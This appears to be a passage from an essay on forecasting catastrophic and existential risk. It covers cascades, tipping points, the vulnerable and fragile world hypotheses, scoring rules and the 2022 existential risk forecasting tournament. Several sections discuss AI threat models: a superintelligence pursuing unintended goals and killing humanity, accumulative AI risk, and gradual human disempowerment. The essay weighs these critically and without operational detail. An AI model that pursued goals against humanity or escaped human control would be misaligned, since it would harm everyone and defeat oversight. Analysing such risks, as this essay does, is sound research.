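A feedback occurs when a change in a system causes further changes in it. Stabilising feedbacks shrink the original change, and destabilising ones add to it. A rise in the price of oil normally leads producers to sell more and drivers to use less, which brings the price down again. But in early 2008 rising prices also attracted speculators, who pushed them higher still, according to *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015). Oil went from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June, and was below $50 by the end of the year.

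In the imaginary pandemic of 2045, absent workers cause services to fail, and failing services keep more workers at home. Suppose that each absence leads to *g* further absences on average. If *g* is less than 1, the first *N* absences eventually grow to:

total = *N* + *gN* + *g*²*N* + … = *N* / (1 − *g*)

If 1,000 people are absent at first, the total is 2,000 when *g* is 0.5 and 10,000 when it is 0.9. When *g* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until everyone is absent. A forecaster who knew only that *g* was between 0.5 and 1 couldn't tell whether the city would have a difficult week or stop working altogether.

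The point at which *g* reaches 1 is a simple example of a tipping point, where a small change can produce a large one that sustains itself. Researchers often picture the system as a ball in a valley. A weak push moves the ball up the slope and it rolls back, but a slightly stronger one sends it over the hill into the next valley. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, point out that this undermines learning by trial and error. A harmful practice can keep paying off until the system crosses the threshold, and then it is usually too late to go back. Fifty years of running a power grid with too few staff are therefore weak evidence about the fifty-first. (Scientists have looked for warning signals before tipping points, but so far these have often been better at explaining past shifts than at predicting new ones.)

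In a cascade, a failure in one part of a system spreads to others. For example, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

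As countries become more closely connected, the record of small disasters becomes a worse guide to large ones. A country whose harvest fails can now import grain, so trade prevents some small famines, but it also means that a failure among the main exporters would affect everyone. Someone who looked only at the record would see fewer famines and might conclude that the world had become safer. The base rates and curves discussed earlier could mislead forecasters in the same way.

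Finally, the effect of an event can depend on what happened before it, which is called path dependence. For example, some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying suddenly stopped, the planet would warm quickly. A war that interrupted the spraying could therefore do much more damage than the same war would if spraying had never begun.

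### Counting the possibilities

Suppose that a forecaster lists ten stresses, such as debt, drought and distrust of government, and wants to consider every way in which three of them could become critical one after another. The first could be any of the ten, the second any of the remaining nine, and the third any of the remaining eight, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences. Each set of three can occur in six different orders, so there are 720 / 6 = 120 sets. A longer list makes this much worse:

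| | Ten stresses | Twenty stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 190 |
| Sets of three | 120 | 1,140 |
| Ordered sequences of three | 720 | 6,840 |

The forecaster also has to know how the stresses affect one another. In each of the 45 pairs, the first stress might worsen the second, the second might worsen the first, both might happen, or neither. This gives 4⁴⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible diagrams, without counting differences in how strong the links are.

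History is of limited help in choosing among pairs of risks, because the Wikipedia count contains only 17 catastrophes that killed at least 1% of humanity, fewer than the number of pairs. Lawrence and colleagues, who study the "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems make one another worse, also worry about the number of combinations. They think analysts can handle two interacting systems without a special concept, but that with three or more the number of possibilities grows very quickly.

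The count of 720 sequences doesn't by itself make prediction hopeless, because most of them may be harmless or impossible, and many of the others may end in much the same way. Ruling out 700 would leave a manageable list of 20. But nobody knows which 700 to rule out, and there are no past cases on the scale of an existential catastrophe to check.

### People who react to forecasts

People's responses during a crisis can also make it worse. Between 2006 and the middle of 2008, the average world price of food nearly doubled. Several major producers banned exports to protect their own populations, which raised prices further for everyone else.

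A credible forecast of a shortage could help cause one, if governments banned exports and households began to hoard. A credible forecast of a pandemic could help prevent one, if it led governments to develop a vaccine in time. The forecast would then look wrong because governments had acted on it. In both cases the forecaster has to predict how people will respond to the forecast, as well as what would have happened without it.

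A forecast can lead people to act in ways that make it wrong, but this is mainly a problem for detailed forecasts. Few people have a reason to behave differently because a historian says that a large war will probably occur this century. But if an intelligence agency says that a particular state will attack in June, both sides may change their plans, and the attack may come in April or not at all.

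The effects of attempts to reduce the danger are also hard to predict, since any institution created to manage a complex system becomes part of it and might make things worse. New technologies can also affect several risks at once. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, give the example of surveillance that uses advanced AI. It might help police catch someone engineering a pandemic. But it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or make nuclear deterrence less stable by revealing the positions of weapons that their owners had thought safe from attack. Whether it increased the total risk would depend on who had it and what other technologies existed.

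### Deep uncertainty

Arnscheidt and colleagues combine these ideas in a framework with four parts. Three are hazards, vulnerability and amplification, as defined in the opening section. The fourth is latent risk, which is dormant now but would become active under certain future conditions. The sudden warming after an interrupted spraying programme is one example. Another is the risk that survivors of a global catastrophe would face because of what people do today, such as using up the most accessible fossil fuels.

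They argue that all four arise largely from within the global system. States and companies create hazards because they gain from doing so, and vulnerability grows in the same way. A company that keeps no spare stock can undercut one that does, although every company doing this makes the whole economy more fragile. The framework identifies three trends behind rising vulnerability:

- **More connections.** The number of air passengers doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which makes it easier for a disease to spread.
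- **Less diversity.** Food production increasingly relies on a few staple grains, a few companies and a few countries.
- **More dependence on technology.** Most people now need industrial farming to survive, and no individual fully understands the systems that support it. (The researcher David Manheim argues that people also lose the older skills and equipment they would need to go back.)

All three trends have benefits, and probably make ordinary years safer. The concern is that they make the worst years worse.

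From this, Arnscheidt and colleagues conclude that much catastrophic risk falls under deep uncertainty, where people can't know or agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. They argue that we should expect surprises because nobody can know the full state of the global system, including all its connections and dependencies, and because such a system can change suddenly and out of proportion to the cause.

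The complexity of interacting risks is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the exact course of a future catastrophe, but a less convincing reason to think we can't know anything about how often catastrophes happen. The epidemics that Marani and colleagues studied all spread through complex societies, and one curve still fitted them. Complexity is compatible with stable statistics when there are enough past cases. There are no past existential catastrophes, so our uncertainty about their frequency comes from the lack of data at least as much as from the complexity.

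### Three patterns of crisis

Homer-Dixon and colleagues think that crises still follow recognisable patterns, and they describe three, which usually occur together. In a "long fuse big bang", a stress builds up slowly until the system can no longer cope and changes abruptly. "Simultaneous stresses" are two or more stresses that combine within one system. Sometimes a breakdown requires all of them, and sometimes any one is enough. This is the same distinction as between the two causes of pump failure in the earlier fault tree. A "ramifying cascade" is a sudden failure that spreads through a network.

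Their main example is the crisis of 2008, which they see as a combined failure of finance and energy. Demand for liquid fuels had been growing by 1–2% a year, while more and more of the world's oil came from declining fields. Cheap credit and weak regulation had filled banks' balance sheets with securities that hardly anyone could value. The price of petrol may have linked the two problems. Many people in the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida had little money to spare and commuted for two hours or more. When petrol passed $4 a gallon in June, more of them could no longer afford their houses. Defaults rose, and the securities backed by their mortgages collapsed in value. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, banks and firms stopped trusting one another, and trade fell worldwide.

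This account is plausible, but Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis. If experts still disagreed seven years later, with all the data available, probably no one could have named the trigger in 2007. The end of the crisis would have been just as hard to foresee, because it depended on central banks agreeing to the largest coordinated intervention in history. The stresses were much easier to see, although an analyst would have had to study oil and mortgages together to notice how one might affect the other.

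The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* (2015) lists four stresses behind the 2008 food crisis: a shrinking supply of good new farmland, diminishing returns from more intensive farming, extreme weather linked to climate change, and high demand from a growing population. Analysts could have measured all four stresses in advance, but none of the four would have indicated that the crisis would come in 2008 rather than 2005 or 2012.

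Lawrence and colleagues build this contrast into a general model. Stresses make the valley shallower over years or decades, then a trigger event lasting days or months pushes the ball out. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) mentions an assassination, a major bankruptcy and a devastating storm as possible triggers. Triggers are usually harder to predict than stresses, but sometimes the trigger is the last increment of the stress, as when gradual warming pushes part of the climate past a threshold. In such cases, better measurements might narrow down when that will happen.

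The model also covers crises that spread between systems. Two systems can share a stress, a crisis in one can set off a crisis in the other, or each can keep making the other worse. Lawrence and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with metronomes on a sliding platform. The metronomes start out of step, but each slightly moves the platform, and soon they all swing together. Crises that happen at the same time may likewise be connected even if nobody can see how. If two crises each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year and are independent, both will happen in the same year about once a century. If the first raises the chance of the second to 50%, both will happen in the same year about once every twenty years.

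The practical advice seems to be to monitor stresses rather than try to predict most triggers. But nobody can directly measure how small a shock would now be enough to destabilize the system. An analyst can report that debt is rising and harvests are getting less reliable without knowing whether the next bankruptcy will start a worldwide crisis.

### Catastrophes without a decisive event

Liu and colleagues think that researchers have concentrated too much on single spectacular events, and call the slower alternatives "boring apocalypses". They treat existential risk as the product of three factors:

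existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Exposure is the contact between a hazard and a vulnerability. When an earthquake is the hazard, for example, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is useful mainly as a reminder that reducing any one of them helps. As one paper puts it, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". If this is right, a list of hazards can identify the kind of catastrophe, but how it would unfold depends mostly on vulnerabilities.

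Vulnerabilities can be classified by their origin. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from failing to act (there is no warning system for supervolcanoes), from negligence (farmers in many countries depend on the same few crops) or from a deliberate choice (some states keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false). Unlike triggers, many vulnerabilities already exist, so researchers can examine them now. But there are far more vulnerabilities than hazards, and most will never contribute to a catastrophe.

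Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In the "decisive" version of AI risk, a superintelligent system abruptly causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord, for example, uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event". In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

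Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals can break into ordinary household devices, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

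The scenario doesn't quite fit Kasirzadeh's claim that a modest disturbance could cause a catastrophe once society is fragile, because a simultaneous attack on three continents is not modest and might have been a disaster in a healthy society too. But it does show why an accumulative catastrophe is hard to forecast. An investigator looking for the event that ended civilisation would find a cyberattack, although by Kasirzadeh's account the same attack might have been survivable fifteen years earlier.

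"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could eventually lose control of its future permanently without any disaster occurring. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems took over more of these roles, institutions would have less and less reason to respond to what people want, and people would have less power to make them. Each step could look sensible at the time, since a company that refused to automate would lose business to one that did. This loss of control is one of the outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki's formula counts separately from catastrophes.

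The mechanism here is fairly specific, but the catastrophe may have no precise date. It would happen when people lost the last chance to reverse the process, and they might not notice that moment or be able to identify it afterwards. A forecaster could still track the process, for example by measuring how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on human work.

### Whether a few hazards matter most

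Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction could accept nearly all of this and still think it makes little difference, because most of the risk may come from a few hazards. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics, for example, is about 4,000 times his estimate of the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth. Even if every such impact were fatal and interactions with other risks doubled the danger, total existential risk would hardly change. On this view, researchers should study two or three hazards thoroughly instead of mapping hundreds of sequences.

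Liu and colleagues concede that a few hazards are so extreme that vulnerability hardly matters, such as a physics experiment that made this part of the universe uninhabitable. A superintelligent system that set out to kill everyone might be another, because it could look for a way around any defence.

The harm from interacting risks may also stop short of extinction. A cascade needs connections to spread, and subsistence farmers and people on remote islands have relatively few. A collapse also breaks some of the connections that carry it. If airlines stop flying because their staff are ill, for example, the disease spreads more slowly. Homer-Dixon and colleagues discuss the objection that their account is "too deterministic and too pessimistic", since past crises have often led people to innovate and adapt. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that most research on interacting risks concerns smaller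 catastrophes than those in their own study.

The last objection is that these theories rarely make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, whereas an astronomer's prediction of an asteroid's path can be proved wrong within months. A historian could use the three flexible patterns to describe almost any crisis after the fact. "Overload", for instance, happens when stress exceeds a society's capacity to cope. Unless someone has measured both in advance, the only evidence that stress exceeded capacity is that the crisis happened. Homer-Dixon and colleagues recognise that their definition requires valid and independent measures, which mostly don't exist.

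The first objection shows at most which hazards to study, not how they would cause an existential catastrophe. As Baum's formula implies, an estimate like Ord's already includes a judgement about what would happen after the outbreak. Vulnerability matters a great deal for a hazard like the 2045 virus, which becomes an existential threat only because essential services fail.

Much earlier catastrophes also provide some evidence. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* cites research suggesting that an asteroid or massive eruptions could cause a mass extinction only if communities of species had already lost some of their resilience. If so, the damage from even the most dramatic hazards depended partly on earlier weaknesses. This is only suggestive, because ecosystems are very different from human societies. The paper recommends studying both sudden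 events and slower or cascading ones.

The second objection is stronger, at least for extinction. Kasirzadeh responds by citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but societies kept functioning through it, so it isn't evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Homer-Dixon and colleagues give a more modest answer, describing a race between humanity's problems and its ability to solve them, and saying nobody can be sure of the outcome.

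Latent risk is a better reply. Survivors of a collapse might live in scattered groups too small to cooperate effectively, and might die out later even though the Earth was still habitable. With the most accessible fossil fuels gone, they might also be unable to industrialise again, although they could take metal from ruined cities more easily than they could mine it. Humanity may have recovered from something comparable before. By one estimate, the population fell to between 3,000 and 10,000 about 70,000 years ago, but both the date and the size of the fall are disputed. Interacting crises seem unlikely to kill everyone unless one of the hazards is already extreme. They could much more easily destroy the present civilisation, and it is very hard to say whether the survivors would rebuild it.

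The objection about testing is the most damaging. Kasirzadeh considers a version of it, that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful, and replies that its complexity is an advantage because it encourages people to monitor how AI risks combine. But monitoring works only if people know what to measure and which values are dangerous, and she accepts that learning this still requires a lot of research, including simulations.

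Some parts of the theory can be tested on a smaller scale. If networks of similar, closely connected parts are more likely to fail all at once, researchers should be able to see this in banks, crops and power grids. Homer-Dixon and colleagues also predicted in 2015 that crises would become faster and more global and would involve more systems at once. The COVID-19 pandemic fits this prediction, but so would many other events, so it is weak evidence for the theory. They suggest a better test: list the crises of the past century and check whether their frequency, type and severity have changed. If the list showed no trend towards larger and more connected crises, the claim that modern connections make the worst crises worse would lose much of its support.

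## Arguments that the outcome is predictable and the route is not

It might be possible to foresee how a series of crises would end even if nobody can foresee how it would unfold. For example, someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a busy station every day can be fairly sure of losing it, without knowing who will take it or when. There are many potential thieves and only one has to act, so not knowing which one hardly affects the forecast.

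People have made arguments of this form about civilisation since at least 1945, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned about the atomic bomb. In a passage quoted in the reference article *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he said it was "not enough to make war rare", because unless people abolished great wars altogether, one would eventually leave London and other cities in rubble. Russell didn't say who would fight this war or when. Any constant annual risk above zero makes such a war almost certain eventually. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one would be 37% after a century and about 0.004% after a thousand years.

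But the risk might not stay constant. If the annual risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every year, the chance of ever having such a war would be only about 10%. Predicting that disaster will happen eventually therefore partly means predicting that people won't reduce the danger fast enough.

### Inventions that destroy their inventors

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has invented one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

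Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

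Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, governments might have closed every physics department, but sooner or later somebody would have worked out the method or leaked it. Some people would then have used it out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of 8 billion contains about 800 of them. One could predict that many cities would be destroyed without identifying any of the 800.

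A black ball could also be a weapon that gives a great advantage to whichever state strikes first, a technology that lets millions of people each gain from doing a little damage that adds up to a disaster, or a technology with a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. Scientists had earlier had to calculate whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they got the Castle Bravo calculation wrong and not that one.

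He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. A vulnerable world could still avoid devastation by leaving the default condition, mainly through much stronger policing and global governance.

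The argument is most convincing about what people would do with a black ball, because we have plenty of evidence that human motives vary. We know much less about whether the urn contains any black balls. If each major invention had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one, there would still be a 90% chance of drawing none in the first thousand. Having drawn none so far is therefore only weak evidence that the urn contains none.

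Other civilisations would be better evidence, since each would have drawn from a similar urn. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the hypothesis with a passage in which Carl Sagan considers why we haven't seen any. Sagan thought despair was premature, because although all technical civilisations might soon destroy themselves, we may just be one of the first.

### Dependence that accumulates

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) argues that civilisation wouldn't be safe even if we could prove that no single invention would destroy it by default, because inventions with beneficial or mixed effects could still add up to a disaster. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

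He illustrates this with farms. An efficient farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith and some draft animals. A farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised computer chips and remote servers. If the servers fail, they may fail for the neighbours too, and the farmer may have no other way to control the irrigation.

In his simplest model, a system needs all of its *N* components, and each fails independently at its own rate *F*:

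failure rate = 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

If there are 100 components and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

This is slightly less than 10%, the sum of the individual rates, but about 95 times the rate for a single component. With 1,000 components, it would be 63%.

The formula covers only the first failure and leaves out repair. Without repair, a system with a 9.5% chance of failing each year would almost certainly fail within a century. If people could replace 99% of failed components before the damage became permanent, the chance of permanent failure would be about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. If each component had an independent backup with the same failure rate, the chance of losing any component and its backup in the same year would fall to about 0.01%.

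Assuming that components fail independently makes some failure more likely but total failure much less likely. If the 100 components could fail only together, the chance of a failure would be 0.1% a year instead of 9.5%, but every failure would be total. When failures are independent, the chance that five or more components fail in the same year is only about 1 in 14 million, so there are nearly always enough working components to help repair the broken ones. Manheim recognises that several uncorrelated failures are very unlikely to coincide, and says that inevitable collapse depends on failures becoming more correlated or larger.

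He gives some evidence that modern systems share hidden weaknesses. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Research on firms in manufacturing, health care and consumer goods found that 12–13% of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back. The Spectre security flaws affected every processor, from any manufacturer, that used a particular technique for speeding up calculations.

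Manheim argues that people have too little incentive to fix such weaknesses. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, however much damage its failure does to others, so it will spend less on reliability than would be best for everyone. Moderate spending can even make things worse, because if failures are rare, people build more on top of a weak system before they discover the weakness.

Manheim answers several objections to his argument. Computer networks are very reliable, but engineers designed them to survive the faults they expected, which leaves them exposed to others. Ecosystems are complex and resilient, but many species can fill each role in them, whereas technology tends to rely on one system and a nearly identical backup. Markets might select for resilience as evolution does, but he thinks they are consolidating instead. He also lists developments that would refute his argument: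 resilient technologies could come to dominate every critical field, resources could become abundant enough to make resilience easy, or hidden weaknesses could become easy to find.

Another objection is that complexity doesn't have to bring fragility if people learn from each failure. Airliners have become much more complex since the 1950s, yet fatal accidents per flight have become much rarer. But engineers had many separate crashes to learn from, and there is only one world economy. Manheim makes a good case that dependence will keep growing, but a weaker one that collapse will become almost certain. He says himself that the risk from farms' dependence is probably not yet critical.

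### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the argument most confidently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides predictions into "easy calls" and "hard calls". Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the hard calls that the book doesn't attempt: when superintelligence will arrive, how developers will build it, and by what steps it would kill people. The easy call is that it would kill them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes the book's principle that "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints", which comes from a passage about how soon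 AI will overtake people.

They support the distinction with everyday examples, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Your lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will be drawn. An ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will end up. They also use the chess program Stockfish, which will beat you even though you can't predict its moves.

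Adler divides Yudkowsky and Soares's case about AI into three claims: a superintelligence would have goals that its developers didn't intend, it could achieve those goals best without thriving humans, and it would be capable of killing everyone. The first two also distinguish a predictable outcome from an unpredictable route. Evolution gave people a taste for fat and sugar, but nobody could have predicted ice cream from that. Yudkowsky and Soares think the exact goals of a superintelligence would be just as unpredictable, but that almost any of them would be easier to achieve without people, who use up resources and might build a rival.

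### What makes an easy call easy

All three everyday forecasts depend on regularities that people have tested many times. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, so anyone can calculate the odds. The ice cube forecast is supported by both long experience and an explanation. A glass of water contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules, and in nearly all of their possible arrangements the heat is evenly spread. Even this forecast depends on the conditions, since the water would freeze solid if the glass were left in a freezer.

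Chess ratings summarise the results of a great many games. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score, on average:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game

TechSpot puts modern Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player ever. With a gap of 800 points, he would score about one point in a hundred games, counting a draw as half a point. The comparison is rough because programs and people mostly play in separate rating systems. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reports an estimated 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating an earlier version, and thinks the real chance is probably much lower.

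These ratings describe games in which both sides start with equal forces. titotal therefore asks how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up before an amateur could win, and notes that an amateur would beat a lone king. In a conflict with a new AI system, people would start with nearly all of the world's resources, and there is no record of such conflicts from which to calculate a rating.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* adds that greater intelligence may matter only on average when the world is very uncertain. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would find it hard to make a better forecast of the weather a year from now. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* describes a related tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that some systems are so complex that nobody, however clever, could predict the specifics,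 but they also expect a superintelligence to design new forms of life quickly. They believe that such a system wouldn't share human limitations, which might be true, but nobody has yet been able to test it.

The comparison with ice is weakest for goals. Physicists know how to count arrangements of molecules, so the claim that almost all of them lead to melted ice has a definite meaning. Nobody knows how to count possible goals, and developers don't choose one at random. They train a system, see how it behaves and train it again. If this process reliably produced goals that left room for people, it wouldn't matter that most possible goals don't.

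Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to give an AI system exact desires. They also argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but that those methods must work the first time on a system that could. This limit is a good reason to distrust reassuring tests, but it also makes their own prediction hard to confirm in advance. Bad behavior in weaker systems would support their claim about desires, but it would not show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

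### Required steps and alternative routes

People can also reach very different probabilities for the same outcome by dividing it up differently. If a catastrophe requires several things to happen, each further requirement makes it less likely, or at best no more likely. If several things could each cause it on their own, each further route makes it more likely, or at least no less likely. In the table, the requirements are independent and have an 80% chance each, and the routes are independent and have a 20% chance each:

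| Number of parts | All are required (80% each) | Any one is enough (20% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% |

Each row adds up to 100%, because avoiding ten dangers is itself an outcome with ten required steps.

Someone who estimated every part correctly would get the same total risk from either diagram. But people who list only requirements can easily underestimate the risk, which was the worry about Carlsmith's six claims, and those who list only routes can overestimate it if they give every imaginable route a few per cent.

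Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires all three of Adler's claims to be true. If each has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. The third claim covers the alternative routes, which are different ways a superintelligence could defeat humanity. Quirk warns that readers may focus on how implausible one scenario is and forget that only one route has to succeed. This is a fair defence of the third claim, but it doesn't support the other two. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

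Separate routes may also share a requirement. Suppose that ten routes each have a 20% chance of succeeding, but all of them require an AI system that can run factories without human help, and there is a 50% chance that such a system is possible. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then about 50%, compared with 89% if the routes were independent. Bostrom's routes similarly all require a sufficiently destructive technology to be possible.

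Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that it is survival that requires many things to go right. Developers would have to give a superintelligence acceptable goals, and their methods would have to keep working once it was too powerful to correct. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the book's thesis except that he would add the word "probably", calls the bad outcome "highly overdetermined" as a default. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen without a special effort to prevent catastrophe, and neither way of dividing up the problem can settle that.

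Yudkowsky and Soares accept that easy calls can fail. Quirk notes their example of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her aircraft broke up in mid-air in 1972, though anyone would have expected her to die. He still objects that their comparison with physics implies the certainty of a natural law. Kraus (2025) also treats the central issues as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Adler isn't certain that the argument is correct either, but thinks that even a 1–2% chance of everyone dying would be far too high to tolerate. That chance may be enough to justify acting, but it is much too low to make the outcome an easy call.

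## How well forecasters have done

Nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction without building a superintelligence. But people have made many forecasts about smaller matters, such as the price of hydrogen or the outbreak of civil wars, whose outcomes are now known. The accuracy of those forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust the same people and methods on existential risk.

### Scoring a forecast

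A single forecast of 70% is hard to call right or wrong, because it allows for either result. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, often with the Brier score:

BS = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

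Suppose two people forecast whether each of four governments will fall next year, and only the first government falls. One forecaster gave probabilities of 80%, 30%, 10% and 20%. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04, which average to a score of 0.045. The other forecaster was certain about all four and was right about three. Three of the squared errors are 0 and the other is 1, so the score is 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time.

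Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out that this rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *q* but states *p*, the score to expect is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, so the forecaster does best by stating *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 70% but says 60% worsens their expected score by 0.01. But someone who believes it is 0.1% and says 1% worsens theirs by only 0.00008, even though this exaggerates the risk tenfold. The Brier score therefore gives forecasters very little incentive to be careful with the probabilities of rare catastrophes.

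A good forecaster should also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Checking this for risks of one in a thousand would take thousands of forecasts. Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 5% of governments fall each year, someone who gives every government a 5% chance of falling will be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts won't show which governments are more likely to fall.

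### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. Some participants were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a study of geopolitical forecasting that gave the name to its top 2% of forecasters, as *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* explains.

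The participants worked through four stages, in which they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both after discussion in teams. They could win money for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rewarding forecasts about 2100 is harder. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback about accuracy comes so slowly. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030, in which participants also predict what the others will say and earn more if they get this right. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it measures knowledge of opinion, so it rewards participants for predicting a mistake that everyone shares.

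The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would count as neither. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
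| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the ratios between their extinction estimates were almost the same, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement is probably about how dangerous the world is in general rather than how any particular hazard would work. *The Extinction Tournament*, a review of the results on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that the groups broadly agreed where there were good past data, as on global warming, and disagreed about things that have never happened.

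Four months of discussion barely changed either side's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions about a future so distant that they would never be shown to be wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

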